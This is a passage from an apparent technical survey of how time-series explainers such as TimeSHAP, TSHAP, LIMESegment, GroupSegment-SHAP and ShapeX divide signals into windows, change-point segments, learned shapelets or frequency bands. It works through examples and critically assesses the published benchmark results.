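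Nayebi and colleagues chose window lengths and thresholds by searching for the best settings on each dataset, whereas Kernel SHAP had nothing to tune. If the search used the same measure as the test, it favoured the windowed versions. Nayebi and colleagues also acknowledge that one threshold can't suit every patient, because the scores sum to the model's output, which makes a given $\delta$ strict for a low predicted risk and lenient for a high one.

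### TimeSHAP's single long window for the past

Some series are already divided into natural segments, such as the logins and payments in a bank's record of a customer. Treating each event as a segment is difficult when there are many events. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts, where the median sequence had about 139 events. Recurrent networks process a sequence one event at a time and carry a summary forward, and often only the last few events affect the output.

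TimeSHAP therefore merges the old events into one segment before it explains anything. It works backwards from the most recent event:

1. Split the sequence into an older part and a recent part, starting with only the last event in the recent part.
2. Query the model with both parts, each part alone, and neither. These four outputs give the exact Shapley values of the two parts.
3. If the older part's value is within a small tolerance of zero, stop and treat that part as one segment.
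4. Otherwise, move one event from the older part to the recent part and repeat.

The outputs with both parts and with neither are the same at every step, so each step needs only two new queries. The number of queries in the search grows linearly with sequence length, while each event the search merges halves the number of masks in the explanation that follows.

Bento and colleagues ran this on 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged as fraud. They allowed 32,000 masks per sequence, enough to try every mask for up to about 15 segments.

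| Tolerance | Median number of segments | Sequences short enough to try every mask | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs, divided by their mean. Merging clearly makes the scores steadier, but at the tolerance of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues chose, the standard deviation is still about as large as the mean. Events with scores near zero can inflate the ratio, but a ratio this high is a reason to run the explainer more than once before relying on the score of a single event.

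The explanations made sense to fraud analysts. The most recent event accounted for 41% of the score on average. In one sequence of 286 events, TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277. The remaining nine included a change of account settings, a login and a transaction, a familiar pattern in account theft. The customer's age also had a high score among the individual variables, and a later audit found that the network wrongly flagged older customers more often.

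Nayebi and colleagues object that the oldest part of a series isn't always the least important, and give the example of an anomaly in the middle of a sequence. TimeSHAP would detect such an anomaly if it changed the output, since step 3 checks the effect of the older part before merging it. But it would then have to keep every later event as a separate segment, even the unimportant ones, so merging would save little computation. As with Dynamic WindowSHAP, the check can also miss old events with large but opposite effects, because these can sum to almost zero, and TimeSHAP would then merge them.

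### TSHAP's two-player formula

TSHAP, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim designed for series with one channel, scores a window by averaging the two measurements suggested at the end of the previous section: its effect when removed from the full signal and its effect when added to filler alone. Let $x_{-w}$ be the signal with window $w$ replaced, and let $x_{+w}$ be filler everywhere except in $w$. The score is

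$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-w}) + f(x_{+w}) - f(r)\bigr]$$

$\phi(w)$ is the window's exact Shapley value in a game with two players, the window and the rest of the series. Sliding WindowSHAP already uses this game for series with one variable. Le Nguyen and Ifrim calculate the value directly from its formula, so they don't need Kernel SHAP to estimate it. The window slides along the series, and each sample's score is the average of $\phi(w)/\ell$ over all the windows that contain it. To reduce the number of queries, TSHAP can score the window at only every few positions and interpolate the rest.

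The number of queries no longer grows exponentially with the number of windows. A series of 200 samples, with a window of 20 and a stride of 5, has 37 window positions. Each position needs two queries, and $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ need one each, so one filler takes 76 queries. Trying every mask for ten fixed windows would take 1,024.

The word "exact" applies to each two-player game separately. Suppose a recording contains three abnormal beats in separate windows, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. For any one beat, removing it changes nothing, because two remain. Adding it to filler raises the output from 0 to 1. Its TSHAP score is therefore

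$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-1)+(1-0)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The three scores sum to 1.5, although the output differs by only 1 between the full recording and the filler. If the three beats were players in a single game, their Shapley values would be ⅓ each and sum to 1. TSHAP instead plays a separate game for each window, in which the beat gets ½ and the rest of the recording gets the other ½. The scores sum to 1 within each game, but the "rest" is different for every window, so the scores of different windows need not sum to 1. With ten redundant beats, each would still get ½ and the total would be 5.

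This can change a ranking. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if any of the three beats is present and 0.3 for an unrelated click. Shapley values rank the click first, with 0.3 against about 0.23 for each beat, while TSHAP ranks the beats first, with 0.35 each against 0.3 for the click. Neither order is a mistake, because the Shapley value divides the credit for redundant evidence, while TSHAP gives each copy half of the credit it would get alone.

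Sliding also blurs the hard boundaries of fixed windows. In a linear model where only one sample matters, every window containing that sample gets its full effect. With a stride of 1 and 20-sample windows, the final scores form a triangle 39 samples wide that peaks at that sample. Le Nguyen and Ifrim noticed that scores spread to irrelevant neighbours and added a second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest). It keeps the windows whose scores are at least about a tenth of the largest, joins consecutive ones into regions, and scores each region as a single window. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) applies the two-player formula to segments between change points instead of sliding windows.

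Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested the methods on synthetic series for which they could define the correct explanation. Each series had 200 samples and contained two bursts of a sine wave. They wrote a program that counts the cycles and decides whether the two frequencies sum to more than 60, and they gave each burst a true score based on how far its frequency was above or below 30. The table shows the time to explain 30 series and the cosine similarity between true and estimated scores, which is 1 when they are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column, from five real UCR datasets, shows how much higher the predicted probability is after zeroing the tenth of the series that most opposes the class than after zeroing the tenth that most supports it, so higher is better.

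| Method | Cosine similarity | Seconds for 30 series | Average gap on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFTIST | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.110 |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.80 | 534 | 0.153 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.91 | 9.3 | 0.194 |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | 0.53 | 56 | 0.176 |
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.91 | 6.0 | 0.213 |
| TSHAP, regions | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.183 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0 | 0.027 |

Sliding windows came closest to the true scores, as expected if fixed boundaries were cutting the bursts. They also blurred the scores. TSHAP gave almost all the samples that mattered a score of the right sign, but only 49% of the samples with a score were correctly marked. Joining windows into regions raised that share to 95% but missed 22% of the samples that mattered. Dynamic WindowSHAP's poor result may be partly due to its settings, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim left at their defaults. It reached 0.87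 when the program output the frequency sum itself.

The results on real data are less convincing. TSHAP with sliding windows had the best average, but on the Wine dataset it scored 0.059, compared with 0.154 for random scores. Five datasets are too few to rank methods whose averages are this close.

### Series with several channels

With several channels, the user has to decide whether a segment covers all of them or only one. The choice changes the number of segments far more than the window length does. One of Nayebi and colleagues' datasets has 62 variables recorded hourly for 120 hours, which could be cut in these ways:

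| Cut | Segments | What the scores can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour windows across all variables | 12 | when |
| One segment per variable, for the whole record | 62 | which variable |
| Ten-hour windows, separate for each variable | 744 | when and which variable |
| Every value separately | 7,440 | when and which variable, to the hour |

Only the first has few enough masks to try them all, which takes 4,096 queries. But it gives a rise in one variable and a fall in another during the same ten hours a single score, so their effects may cancel out.

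Stationary WindowSHAP uses the third cut, with the same boundaries for every variable. Nayebi and colleagues list this as a limitation because variables change at different rates. In their intensive-care data, a laboratory result keeps its last value until the next test. Short windows split this flat stretch into several segments that carry the same information, while a window long enough for laboratory results may be too long for heart rate. The dynamic version splits a variable's windows only where their scores are high, so each variable can have its own boundaries. The sliding version has an inside and an outside segment for each variable, so 62 variables make 124 segments at every position. There are far too many segments to try every mask, and the simple four-query calculation no longer applies.

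TimeSHAP scores events across all variables and variables across all events, in two separate runs. It then gives individual scores only to values where an important event meets an important variable, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events, two of them important, and 10 variables, three of them important, this leaves 13 segments instead of 600. The grouping could hide a value that matters only in combination with others, or one whose event also contains a value with the opposite effect, because its event and variable may both score low.

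*ShaTS* (2025) can use one segment per sensor for the whole time window being explained. It explains alarms in industrial equipment with 44 sensors and actuators, where an operator may mainly need to know which device to inspect. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups related channels as well as neighbouring times. For ECG recordings with 12,000 values, this produced about 32 segments on average.

### Measured savings in time

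On Nayebi and colleagues' 62-variable dataset, Kernel SHAP on single values took about 104 seconds and 90 GB of memory. Merging ten neighbouring hours cut the processor time by 80%. *ShaTS* divides the input in a way that doesn't depend on its length. There were always 44 scores to compute, so the running time stayed nearly constant as the input grew. Ordinary SHAP, with scores added up by sensor afterwards, soon exceeded the one-second limit for real-time use.

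Comparisons between methods depend heavily on the software and the number of masks. Stationary WindowSHAP took 534 seconds in Le Nguyen and Ifrim's test, but a different Shapley estimator with ten segments took 7.9 seconds on the same series and reached the same cosine similarity of 0.80. This suggests that fixed windows alone don't explain WindowSHAP's long running time. On the real datasets, stationary WindowSHAP took more than five hours, TSHAP seven minutes and LEFTIST 16 seconds.

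*GroupSegment-SHAP* reports that Kernel SHAP without windows was the fastest method on ECGs, at 0.08 seconds per recording, against 0.25 for WindowSHAP, 0.28 for TSHAP and 29.7 for TimeSHAP. Kernel SHAP can be quick even with 12,000 separate values because it can stop after any number of masks, but a small number isn't enough to distinguish the values' effects. The result therefore doesn't contradict the savings from windows. A fair comparison would give each method enough queries for its scores to settle and then measure the time.

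## Segments that follow the shape of the signal

Equal-length windows can split an event between segments. Several explainers instead place segment boundaries where the signal changes.

People who want segment boundaries to follow the shape of the signal have two views of what makes a good segment. In the first view, the signal behaves the same way throughout the segment, like the flat line between two heartbeats. All samples in a segment share one score, which is easier to justify if they are alike. In the second, a segment is one recognisable pattern, such as the whole main spike of a heartbeat.

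Schlegel and colleagues argue for segments that follow patterns in the signal, as a counterpart to the patches of similar pixels that LIME uses in photographs. They point out that meaningful patterns, unlike fixed windows, vary in length. In their slides, *TS MULE Presentation* (2021), they add that a fixed grid cuts every channel at the same times.

A segmentation method that looks for homogeneous stretches may split a spike into its rise and its fall, while one that looks for patterns keeps the spike whole. *TimeSeg*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that explainers that try to highlight patterns in time often lack a principled definition of a meaningful segment.

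### Change points and the PELT algorithm

Statisticians call the search for homogeneous stretches change point detection. It starts with a cost that measures how uneven a stretch is. A common choice is the squared error around the stretch's own mean. For samples $s+1$ to $t$, that is

$$C(s,t) = \sum_{i=s+1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_{s,t})^2$$

where $\bar{x}_{s,t}$ is the mean of those samples. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) uses this cost to cut machine-health signals for LIME and SHAP, alongside equal-length windows. A flat stretch costs nothing, and a stretch with a step in the middle costs a lot. Splitting the stretch from $u$ to $w$ at a point $v$ saves

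$$C(u,w) - C(u,v) - C(v,w)$$

Centre Borelli describes a simple detector that calculates this saving in a fixed-length window around each point and puts change points where the saving peaks.

Splitting a stretch never raises the total squared error, so minimising the error alone would make every sample its own segment. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) therefore adds a penalty $\beta$ for each change point. It looks for the number of change points $m$ and the positions $\tau_1 < \ldots < \tau_m$ that minimise

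$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} C(\tau_i, \tau_{i+1}) + \beta m$$

with $\tau_0 = 0$ and $\tau_{m+1} = T$. Trying every combination would take far too long, so PELT builds the answer up one sample at a time. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest total for the first $t$ samples. The last segment has to start just after some earlier point $s$, which gives

$$F(t) = \min_{0 \le s < t} \bigl[F(s) + C(s,t) + \beta\bigr], \qquad F(0) = -\beta$$

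The starting value cancels the penalty for the first segment, which has no change point before it.

For the eight-sample signal from earlier, $(1,1,3,3,1,1,4,1)$, with $\beta = 2$, $F(2) = 0$ because the first two samples are equal. The first four samples have a cost of 4 as a single segment. A change point after sample 2 makes both pieces flat and leaves only the penalty, so $F(4) = 2$. Continuing to the end gives $F(8) = 8$, with five segments: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7 and 8.

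PELT prunes candidates for the last change point. If $F(s) + C(s,t) \ge F(t)$, then a change point at $t$ will always be at least as good as one at $s$, however the signal continues, so PELT can discard $s$. In the example, only points 2 and 4 remain candidates after sample 4. The result is still exact, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series if change points keep occurring as the series gets longer.

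PELT requires the user to choose $\beta$ instead of a window length, and the result can depend sharply on that choice. In the example, penalties below about 2.67 give five segments, penalties between about 2.67 and 2.77 give three, and higher penalties give one. The result also depends on the cost function. Squared error around the mean suits shifts in level, but a change from steady to erratic behaviour at the same level needs a cost function that accounts for variance. Skandali tests two standard penalties, BIC and AIC, along with several cost functions and minimum segment lengths.

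### NNSegment and LIMESegment

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, adapted LIME to time series by changing its segments, its filler and its measure of closeness. Their segmentation algorithm, NNSegment, compares pieces of the signal with each other instead of with a mean. A University of Würzburg lecture breaks it into these steps:

1. Slide a window of fixed length along the series.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of windows, and find each window's nearest neighbour, the window that correlates with it most strongly.
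3. Join adjacent windows if the nearest neighbour of one is the next.
4. Calculate the ratio of mean to standard deviation on each side of a piece, and merge the piece with the side it resembles more. Repeat until the number of segments matches the user's choice.

In the third step, as Papadeas and colleagues describe it, NNSegment flags a change point where adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours. Richards (2023) explains the premise behind the method in *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection*, an undergraduate project that applied LIMESegment to data from wearable devices. A series mixes stretches that resemble each other with anomalous stretches that don't, so similarity alone can't define a segment.

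Correlation ignores both level and scale. If a signal jumps to a higher level but keeps the same shape, windows before and after the jump still match perfectly, and only the fourth step can detect the difference. Perfectly flat windows are a problem for both steps because the formulas divide by the standard deviation, which is zero. The user sets the number of segments, so NNSegment determines only where the boundaries fall.

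LIMESegment also replaces LIME's measure of closeness. Standard LIME can count the removed segments, in which case removing a flat stretch moves a copy as far from the original as removing a spike. LIMESegment instead compares the two signals with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses time to line them up:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,x')^2 = \min_{\text{paths}} \sum_{(i,j)} d(x_i, x'_j)$$

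A path is a list of matched samples. It starts by matching the first samples of the two signals, ends by matching their last, and never moves backwards in either, though one sample may match several. The signals $(0,0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,0)$ have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 but a DTW distance of zero, because a path can match the two peaks. Zhao and colleagues think DTW is a more accurate measure of locality because it ignores shifts in time.

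That tolerance is less useful for altered copies than for separate recordings, because an explainer replaces values without shifting them in time. Replacing the second half of a plateau turns $(0,1,1,0)$ into $(0,1,0,0)$. The warping distance between the two is again zero, so the copy gets full weight, as if it were unchanged. But the change matters if the classifier responds to how long the plateau lasts, as an ECG classifier might respond to the length of an interval.

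Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. Part of that result comes from its filler, a steady background frequency taken from the signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the segments.

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, give figures for LIMESegment, two fixed-window methods and their own method on 12 UCR datasets, averaged over five kinds of network. Their faithfulness score reverses the highest-scored segment in time and measures how far the model's confidence in the true class falls. Their robustness score measures how well an explanation withstands noise. Averaging their results over the 12 datasets gives:

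| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Guillemé and colleagues (LEFTIST) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Neves and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| LIMESegment | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| InteDisUX | 0.46 | 0.76 |

LIMESegment was more faithful than both fixed-window methods on 10 of the 12 datasets and more robust on 11. However, the faithfulness score is not adjusted for segment length, and reversing a third of a recording disturbs the recording more than reversing a tenth. LIMESegment used only three segments per series in these tests, so its segments were long.

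Three segments allow only eight masks, so most of LIMESegment's 100 altered copies are duplicates. Tran and colleagues object that this leaves the regression with too little data, but eight copies are enough when the filler is fixed, because repeating a mask then adds nothing. The drawback of three segments is that they locate the evidence only roughly.

### Six ways to cut in TS-MULE

TS-MULE extends LIME to forecasting models and lets the user choose among six ways to segment the series. Two of them, equal-length windows and exponential windows, ignore the shape of the signal. Exponential windows get longer towards the end of the series. Schlegel and colleagues say that these windows put more weight on the latest values. Their length also means that they locate the evidence least precisely there. TimeSHAP instead merges the oldest events and keeps the latest ones separate.

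Three of TS-MULE's cuts use the matrix profile, which lists the distance from each position of a sliding window to the most similar window elsewhere in the series. Each window is first rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Low distances mark patterns that repeat, and high distances mark unusual stretches. NNSegment's search finds the same most similar window, because the squared distance between two rescaled windows of $m$ samples with correlation $r$ is $2m(1-r)$. NNSegment uses that window's position, while TS-MULE uses the distance to it.

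The slopes cut puts its boundaries where the matrix profile changes most steeply. The other two, bins-min and bins-max, divide the profile's range into $k$ bins and group neighbouring points whose windows fall in the same bin. A point that lies in several windows takes the lowest bin in bins-min and the highest in bins-max.

The last segmentation method uses SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation), which divides the signal's range into horizontal bands and gives each band a letter. Each run of the same letter becomes a segment, so a series that reads *aaabbaccc* has four. TS-MULE starts with three bands and adds more until the number of segments is within 10% of the user's target. SAX is poorly suited to keeping a recognisable pattern in one segment, because a tall spike crosses each band on the way up and again on the way down, which breaks it into short pieces.

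Schlegel and colleagues tested the cuts on two sets of Beijing air-quality data and one of motorway traffic, with three kinds of network. They replaced the highest-scored values with zeros and divided the change in forecast error by the change after replacing random values. A score above 1 means that the explanation did better than chance. The scores for the SAX cut were:

| Dataset | Input length | Convolutional network | Dense network | Recurrent network |
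|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Quality 2.5 | 24 | 1.24 | 2.58 | 2.23 |
| Beijing Multi-Site Air Quality | 24 | 1.10 | 8.00 | 4.15 |
| Metro Interstate Traffic | 72 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 7.34 |

SAX beat chance every time, but on the multi-site data its score was seven times higher for one network than for another. Comparing all six cuts, Schlegel and colleagues found that equal-length windows worked well for short inputs and slopes worked better for long ones. None of their new cuts seemed to work for the dense network on traffic data, possibly because its forecasts were much worse than the other networks'. They call the results preliminary and recommend starting with equal-length windows. Their conclusion that the new cuts improve explanations in most cases is stronger than this evidence supports.

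### Grouping channels and time together

When a series has several channels, a change may affect only some of them. *GroupSegment-SHAP* gives each group of related channels its own boundaries. It takes in the series, the trained model and a background set of training examples, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, and cluster the channels accordingly. The measure is HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion), which also detects nonlinear relationships. For 12-lead ECGs, it paired neighbouring chest leads, V2 with V3 and V4 with V5.
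2. Within each group, look for a time at which the distribution of values shifts. If the shift passes a significance test, cut there and search both parts again.
3. Treat each group's stretch between two cuts as one segment, and estimate its Shapley value from random orders of joining, with each channel's average as filler.

The second step measures a shift by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $k$ is a function that gives the similarity of two samples, and $\bar{k}$ is its average over pairs, then for the samples $L$ before a possible cut and $R$ after it,

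$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(L,L) + \bar{k}(R,R) - 2\,\bar{k}(L,R)$$

This is close to zero if samples resemble those across the cut as much as those on their own side. It responds to changes in level, spread and the relationship between channels. But it ignores the order of the samples, so a rise from 1 to 10 and a fall from 10 to 1 look the same. The significance test shuffles the samples as if they were interchangeable, but neighbouring samples of a smooth signal aren't, so the test will probably find too many change points. A minimum segment length and a cap on the number of segments limit the excess.

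The main test compares five earlier SHAP methods on a recurrent network. It replaces the highest-scored values with averages and adds up the increase in the model's error, so a higher total is better. The strongest competing method was usually SequenceSHAP, which also finds segments of varying length but uses the same boundaries for every channel.

| Dataset | Best rival | Rival's result | GroupSegment-SHAP |
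|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone activity recognition | SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 3.955 |
| Load on an electrical transformer | TSHAP | 24.411 | 26.524 |
| ECG, normal or abnormal | SequenceSHAP | 0.132 | 0.171 |
| Next-day S&P 500 return | SequenceSHAP | 0.000037 | 0.000059 |

It also had the best result on all four datasets when the model was a transformer or a Mamba network. But it took 2.4 seconds per ECG, about ten times as long as WindowSHAP.

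On synthetic data where the relevant channels and times were known, the area highlighted by GroupSegment-SHAP overlapped the true area by 0.40 on average (shared area divided by combined area), against 0.32 for SequenceSHAP. *GroupSegment-SHAP* acknowledges that this test may favour its own method because the true areas were themselves groups of channels over stretches of time. Even with that possible advantage, an overlap of 0.40 is modest.

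Another experiment on the transformer data separates the effect of the cuts from the effect of the grouping. Each row uses the same number of fixed windows as change-point segments.

| Channels | Change-point cuts | Fixed windows | Average number of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 | 24 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 | 41 |

On this one dataset, cutting at change points helped only when the channels were grouped. Compared with cutting without regard to the signal, it improved the result by 11% with grouped channels but made it 13% worse with separate channels.

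The minimum segment length had a smaller effect. Varying it from 4 to 16 samples on the transformer data gave results between 26.5 and 28.9, with the best result at 10 samples. *GroupSegment-SHAP* calls this variation modest, although it is about as large as the method's 9% lead over TSHAP on the same data. The test compares only the total rise in error, so two settings could have similar totals and still highlight different moments.

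To test the effect of the background set, the experimenters explained one recording from each dataset ten times, using a different background set each time, and compared the resulting maps. GroupSegment-SHAP's maps stayed very similar on all four datasets. WindowSHAP and TSHAP were also fairly stable, the stability of TimeSHAP and SequenceSHAP varied by dataset, and Kernel SHAP on single values changed most. One recording per dataset is limited evidence. The test may also have been easy to pass, because only the background's averages enter the calculation, and the averages of large random samples hardly differ.

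### When the model ignores the change

PELT, NNSegment, TS-MULE and GroupSegment-SHAP all set their boundaries without using the model being explained, so they may place a boundary at a change in the signal that the model ignores. Suppose an electrode slips during an ECG and the baseline jumps, but the classifier has learned to ignore the baseline. A change-point detector will probably cut at the jump. An extra boundary may do no harm, but if the user has asked for only three segments, the cut at the jump leaves one fewer boundary for separating the waves that the classifier uses.

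The model may also treat samples differently within a homogeneous segment, even though their values are alike. PELT's five segments fit the eight-sample signal perfectly, but the earlier example model treats samples 3 and 4 in opposite ways. Both lie in the same flat segment, so their effects cancel when zero is the filler.

In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly object that existing segmentation methods mainly detect statistical change points or extract stretches unrelated to the class. They instead use class labels to choose the segments, whereas Tran and colleagues use the model itself.

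### Merging segments with the model's help

InteDisUX, the method of Tran and colleagues, starts from many short segments and merges them. Its inputs are a series, a neural network and the number of equal segments to start from. It needs the network's gradients, so it doesn't work on a true black box. It scores each segment by adding up the integrated gradients of its samples, and Tran and colleagues call this sum the segment-level integrated gradient. When two segments merge, the method adds their scores instead of calculating a new one from scratch. Because the scores are sums, opposite effects within a segment still cancel.

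In each round, the algorithm tries merging every pair of neighbouring segments and calculates two gains for each merger. The discrimination gain is the increase in the average Hausdorff distance between consecutive segments around the merger. This distance is large if some point in one segment is far from every point in the other. The faithfulness gain is the increase in the faithfulness score described above, and computing it requires running the model on a partly reversed signal. Among the mergers for which neither gain is negative, the algorithm picks the one with the highest discrimination gain. It stops when there are no such mergers.

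The number of segments can therefore differ between series. It varied among the pedestrian counts in the Chinatown dataset, where events differ from day to day, but was nearly constant in a dataset of hand outlines.

InteDisUX was more faithful than LIMESegment on all 12 datasets and more robust on eight. Tran and colleagues then tested the parts separately:

| Change | More faithful on | More robust on |
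|---|---|---|
| Keep LIMESegment's segments, score them with gradients instead of LIME | 11 of 12 datasets | 5 of 12 |
| Then replace those segments with ones merged by shape alone | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Then also require a non-negative faithfulness gain | 12 of 12 | not clearly worse |

Most of the improvement over LIMESegment's faithfulness thus appeared before the segments changed. Merging by shape alone made explanations more stable, but was as likely to lower their faithfulness as to raise it. Using the model to approve mergers raised faithfulness in every case, but this comparison is circular because the algorithm rejects mergers that lower the score used in the test. A test with a different measure of faithfulness would be more convincing. The faithfulness score also requires the true class, which is unknown for a new recording, but the predicted class could be used instead.

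InteDisUX combines the model's response with the shape of the signal, which Dynamic WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP do not. Tran and colleagues describe it as the first work to use the model's information to improve the segments of a time series explanation, but Dynamic WindowSHAP, published in 2023, already split windows according to their Shapley values, and TimeSHAP already merged old events after checking their effect on the output.

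### Cutting at learned patterns

ShapeX, by Huang and colleagues, looks for shapelets. A shapelet was originally a short stretch of a real series that is typical of one class. In newer methods, including ShapeX, it is a pattern learned from the whole dataset.

ShapeX first trains a separate network on labelled series. The network slides each of $N$ shapelets along a series and measures the match at each time step. It then converts the matches into activations that sum to 1 across the shapelets at every step. Training adjusts the shapelets so that the activations predict the class label, each shapelet resembles the stretch of the series it matches best, and the shapelets differ from each other.

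To explain a new series, ShapeX defines each shapelet's segment as the time steps where that shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold $\Omega$. It then estimates Shapley values by running the model with different segments kept or replaced. Each removed stretch is replaced with a straight line between its ends. To save time, ShapeX considers only combinations of segments that connect to each other.

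A time step where no activation exceeds $\Omega$ belongs to no segment. Under the published formula, ShapeX replaces such steps in every altered copy, so the scores divide up the model's output for a signal that already lacks the original values at those steps. If the model relies on evidence outside the shapelets, no segment can receive credit for it.

Huang and colleagues compared ShapeX with seven explainers, none of which is a windowed version of SHAP. On four synthetic datasets with known relevant stretches, they measured how well each explainer ranked relevant time steps above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). ShapeX beat the second-best method by 58% on average, but much of that average comes from a 146% gain on one dataset. The gains on two of the others were 35% and 27%. On real ECGs, where the correct answer was the QRS complex (the main spike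 of the heartbeat), ShapeX scored 0.72 and TimeX++, which scores time steps individually, scored 0.66.

They also replaced the lowest-scored time steps on 112 UCR datasets and checked how well the model still classified the series. ShapeX had the highest average performance at every level of replacement. On two datasets, they replaced its segments with equal-length ones, and performance dropped. This is their only direct test of learned segments against a fixed grid, and two datasets are too few to show how often the advantage holds.

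The results depend heavily on the quality of the shapelets. On the ECGs, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.24 when training no longer required shapelets to resemble the signal, and to 0.37 when it no longer required them to differ from one another. Shapelets from ShapeFormer, an existing classifier, gave 0.47. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of shapelets, their length and the threshold may need tuning for each dataset.

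Another of their ablations casts doubt on what the ECG test measures. It used the shapelet activations directly as scores, without forming segments or calculating Shapley values. The activations come from the separate network and the class labels, so this version never runs the model it is supposed to explain, yet it scored 0.70, higher than TimeX++. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding the part of a heartbeat that distinguishes the classes, whether or not the model uses that part.

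Huang and colleagues say that ShapeX reveals causes and not just correlations, because keeping or removing a segment intervenes on the model's input. This argument holds for its Shapley values, but it holds equally for Shapley values of equal-length windows. The shapelets reflect what separates the classes in the data, so if two classifiers learned the same task from different parts of the heartbeat, ShapeX would cut a recording in the same places for both, and only the Shapley values could show the difference.

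## Frequency bands and time-frequency regions

Time segments work poorly when sounds overlap. If a singer and a guitarist perform together throughout a clip, every time window contains both, and replacing a window removes both. The explainer can show when the evidence occurred but not whether it came from the voice or the guitar.

Time windows can fail to show which of two simultaneous sounds a model responds to. Suppose a linear detector multiplies a recording by a 200 Hz sine wave and adds up the products, so that it responds only to a 200 Hz hum. The recording contains the hum and an equally loud 1,000 Hz whistle, both from start to finish. With ten equal windows and silence as the filler, each window scores a tenth of the output. Those scores are correct, but they would be the same if the detector responded to the whistle instead. If the segments are two frequency bands, the band with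 the hum scores the whole output and the band with the whistle scores zero.

To use frequency bands, the explainer splits the signal into components $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(d)}$, one per band, which add up to $x$. If $r^{(k)}$ is the filler for band $k$, the altered copy for a mask $z$ is

$$h_x(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl[z_k x^{(k)} + (1-z_k)\, r^{(k)}\bigr]$$

Each frequency component runs the full length of the recording, so removing one band can change every sample. The scores therefore show which frequencies matter but not when. A time-frequency region is bounded in both time and frequency, so its score can show both. Mujkanovic and colleagues' timeXplain offers frequency bands as an alternative to its time slices, and SoundLIME can use time segments, frequency bands or time-frequency regions.

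### SoundLIME's three kinds of segment

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) introduced SoundLIME to provide explanations that people could relate to what they hear. Many audio classifiers take as input mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), numbers that summarise the shape of a short sound's spectrum. Even a small decision tree is hard to interpret if its rules are thresholds on the third and fifth of these numbers.

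The three versions of SoundLIME differ only in their segments:

- The temporal version cuts the recording into time windows.
- The spectral version takes a Fourier transform of the whole excerpt and treats the magnitude at each frequency as a segment.
- The time-frequency version cuts a spectrogram into rectangular blocks.

The rest is ordinary LIME. In 2020, Mishra and others studied the separate problem of what to put in a removed segment. The 2017 experiments and the code on the project page, *SoundLIME* by saum25, cover only the temporal and time-frequency versions.

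### Explaining singing detectors

Mishra and colleagues applied the temporal version to two classifiers that decide whether a one-second excerpt contains singing. A decision tree had an accuracy of 71.4%, and a random forest, a set of 64 trees that vote, had 76.3%. Singing made up 57.5% of the test data, so both did better than always answering "singing".

The explainer cut each excerpt into ten windows of 100 milliseconds, drew 1,000 masks and reported the three most influential windows. In two excerpts with singing throughout, most of the windows reported for the tree also contained a strong instrumental onset, the start of a loud note. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the tree was responding to these onsets, so they examined two excerpts that each had only 400 milliseconds of singing.

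| Excerpt | Windows with singing | Decision tree's top three | Random forest's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing at the start | 0–3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| Singing at the end | 6–9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

Only two of the tree's six windows contained singing, compared with five of the forest's. If six windows were chosen at random, an average of 2.4 would contain singing. Yet the tree had given the two excerpts probabilities of 0.80 and 0.92 for singing. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the tree fails to generalise despite its accuracy. The explanations give reason to suspect this, but both excerpts come from the same song. A stronger test would add instrumental onsets to music without singing and check whether the tree's output rises.

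For the time-frequency version, they used a convolutional network that takes in 1.6 seconds of sound as a mel-spectrogram, whose frequency bands get wider towards higher frequencies, roughly matching human hearing. They cut the spectrogram into six columns of about 266 milliseconds and four rows of 20 frequency bands. The resulting 24 blocks allow almost 17 million possible masks, of which they sampled 2,000.

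Mishra and colleagues describe an example in which a singer performs over instruments for the first 900 milliseconds, and then the instruments continue alone. When they converted the three highest-scoring blocks back to sound, they heard singing in all three. The blocks with the most negative scores were all after one second. One would expect these results from a network that detects singing, although each block can still contain both voice and instruments.

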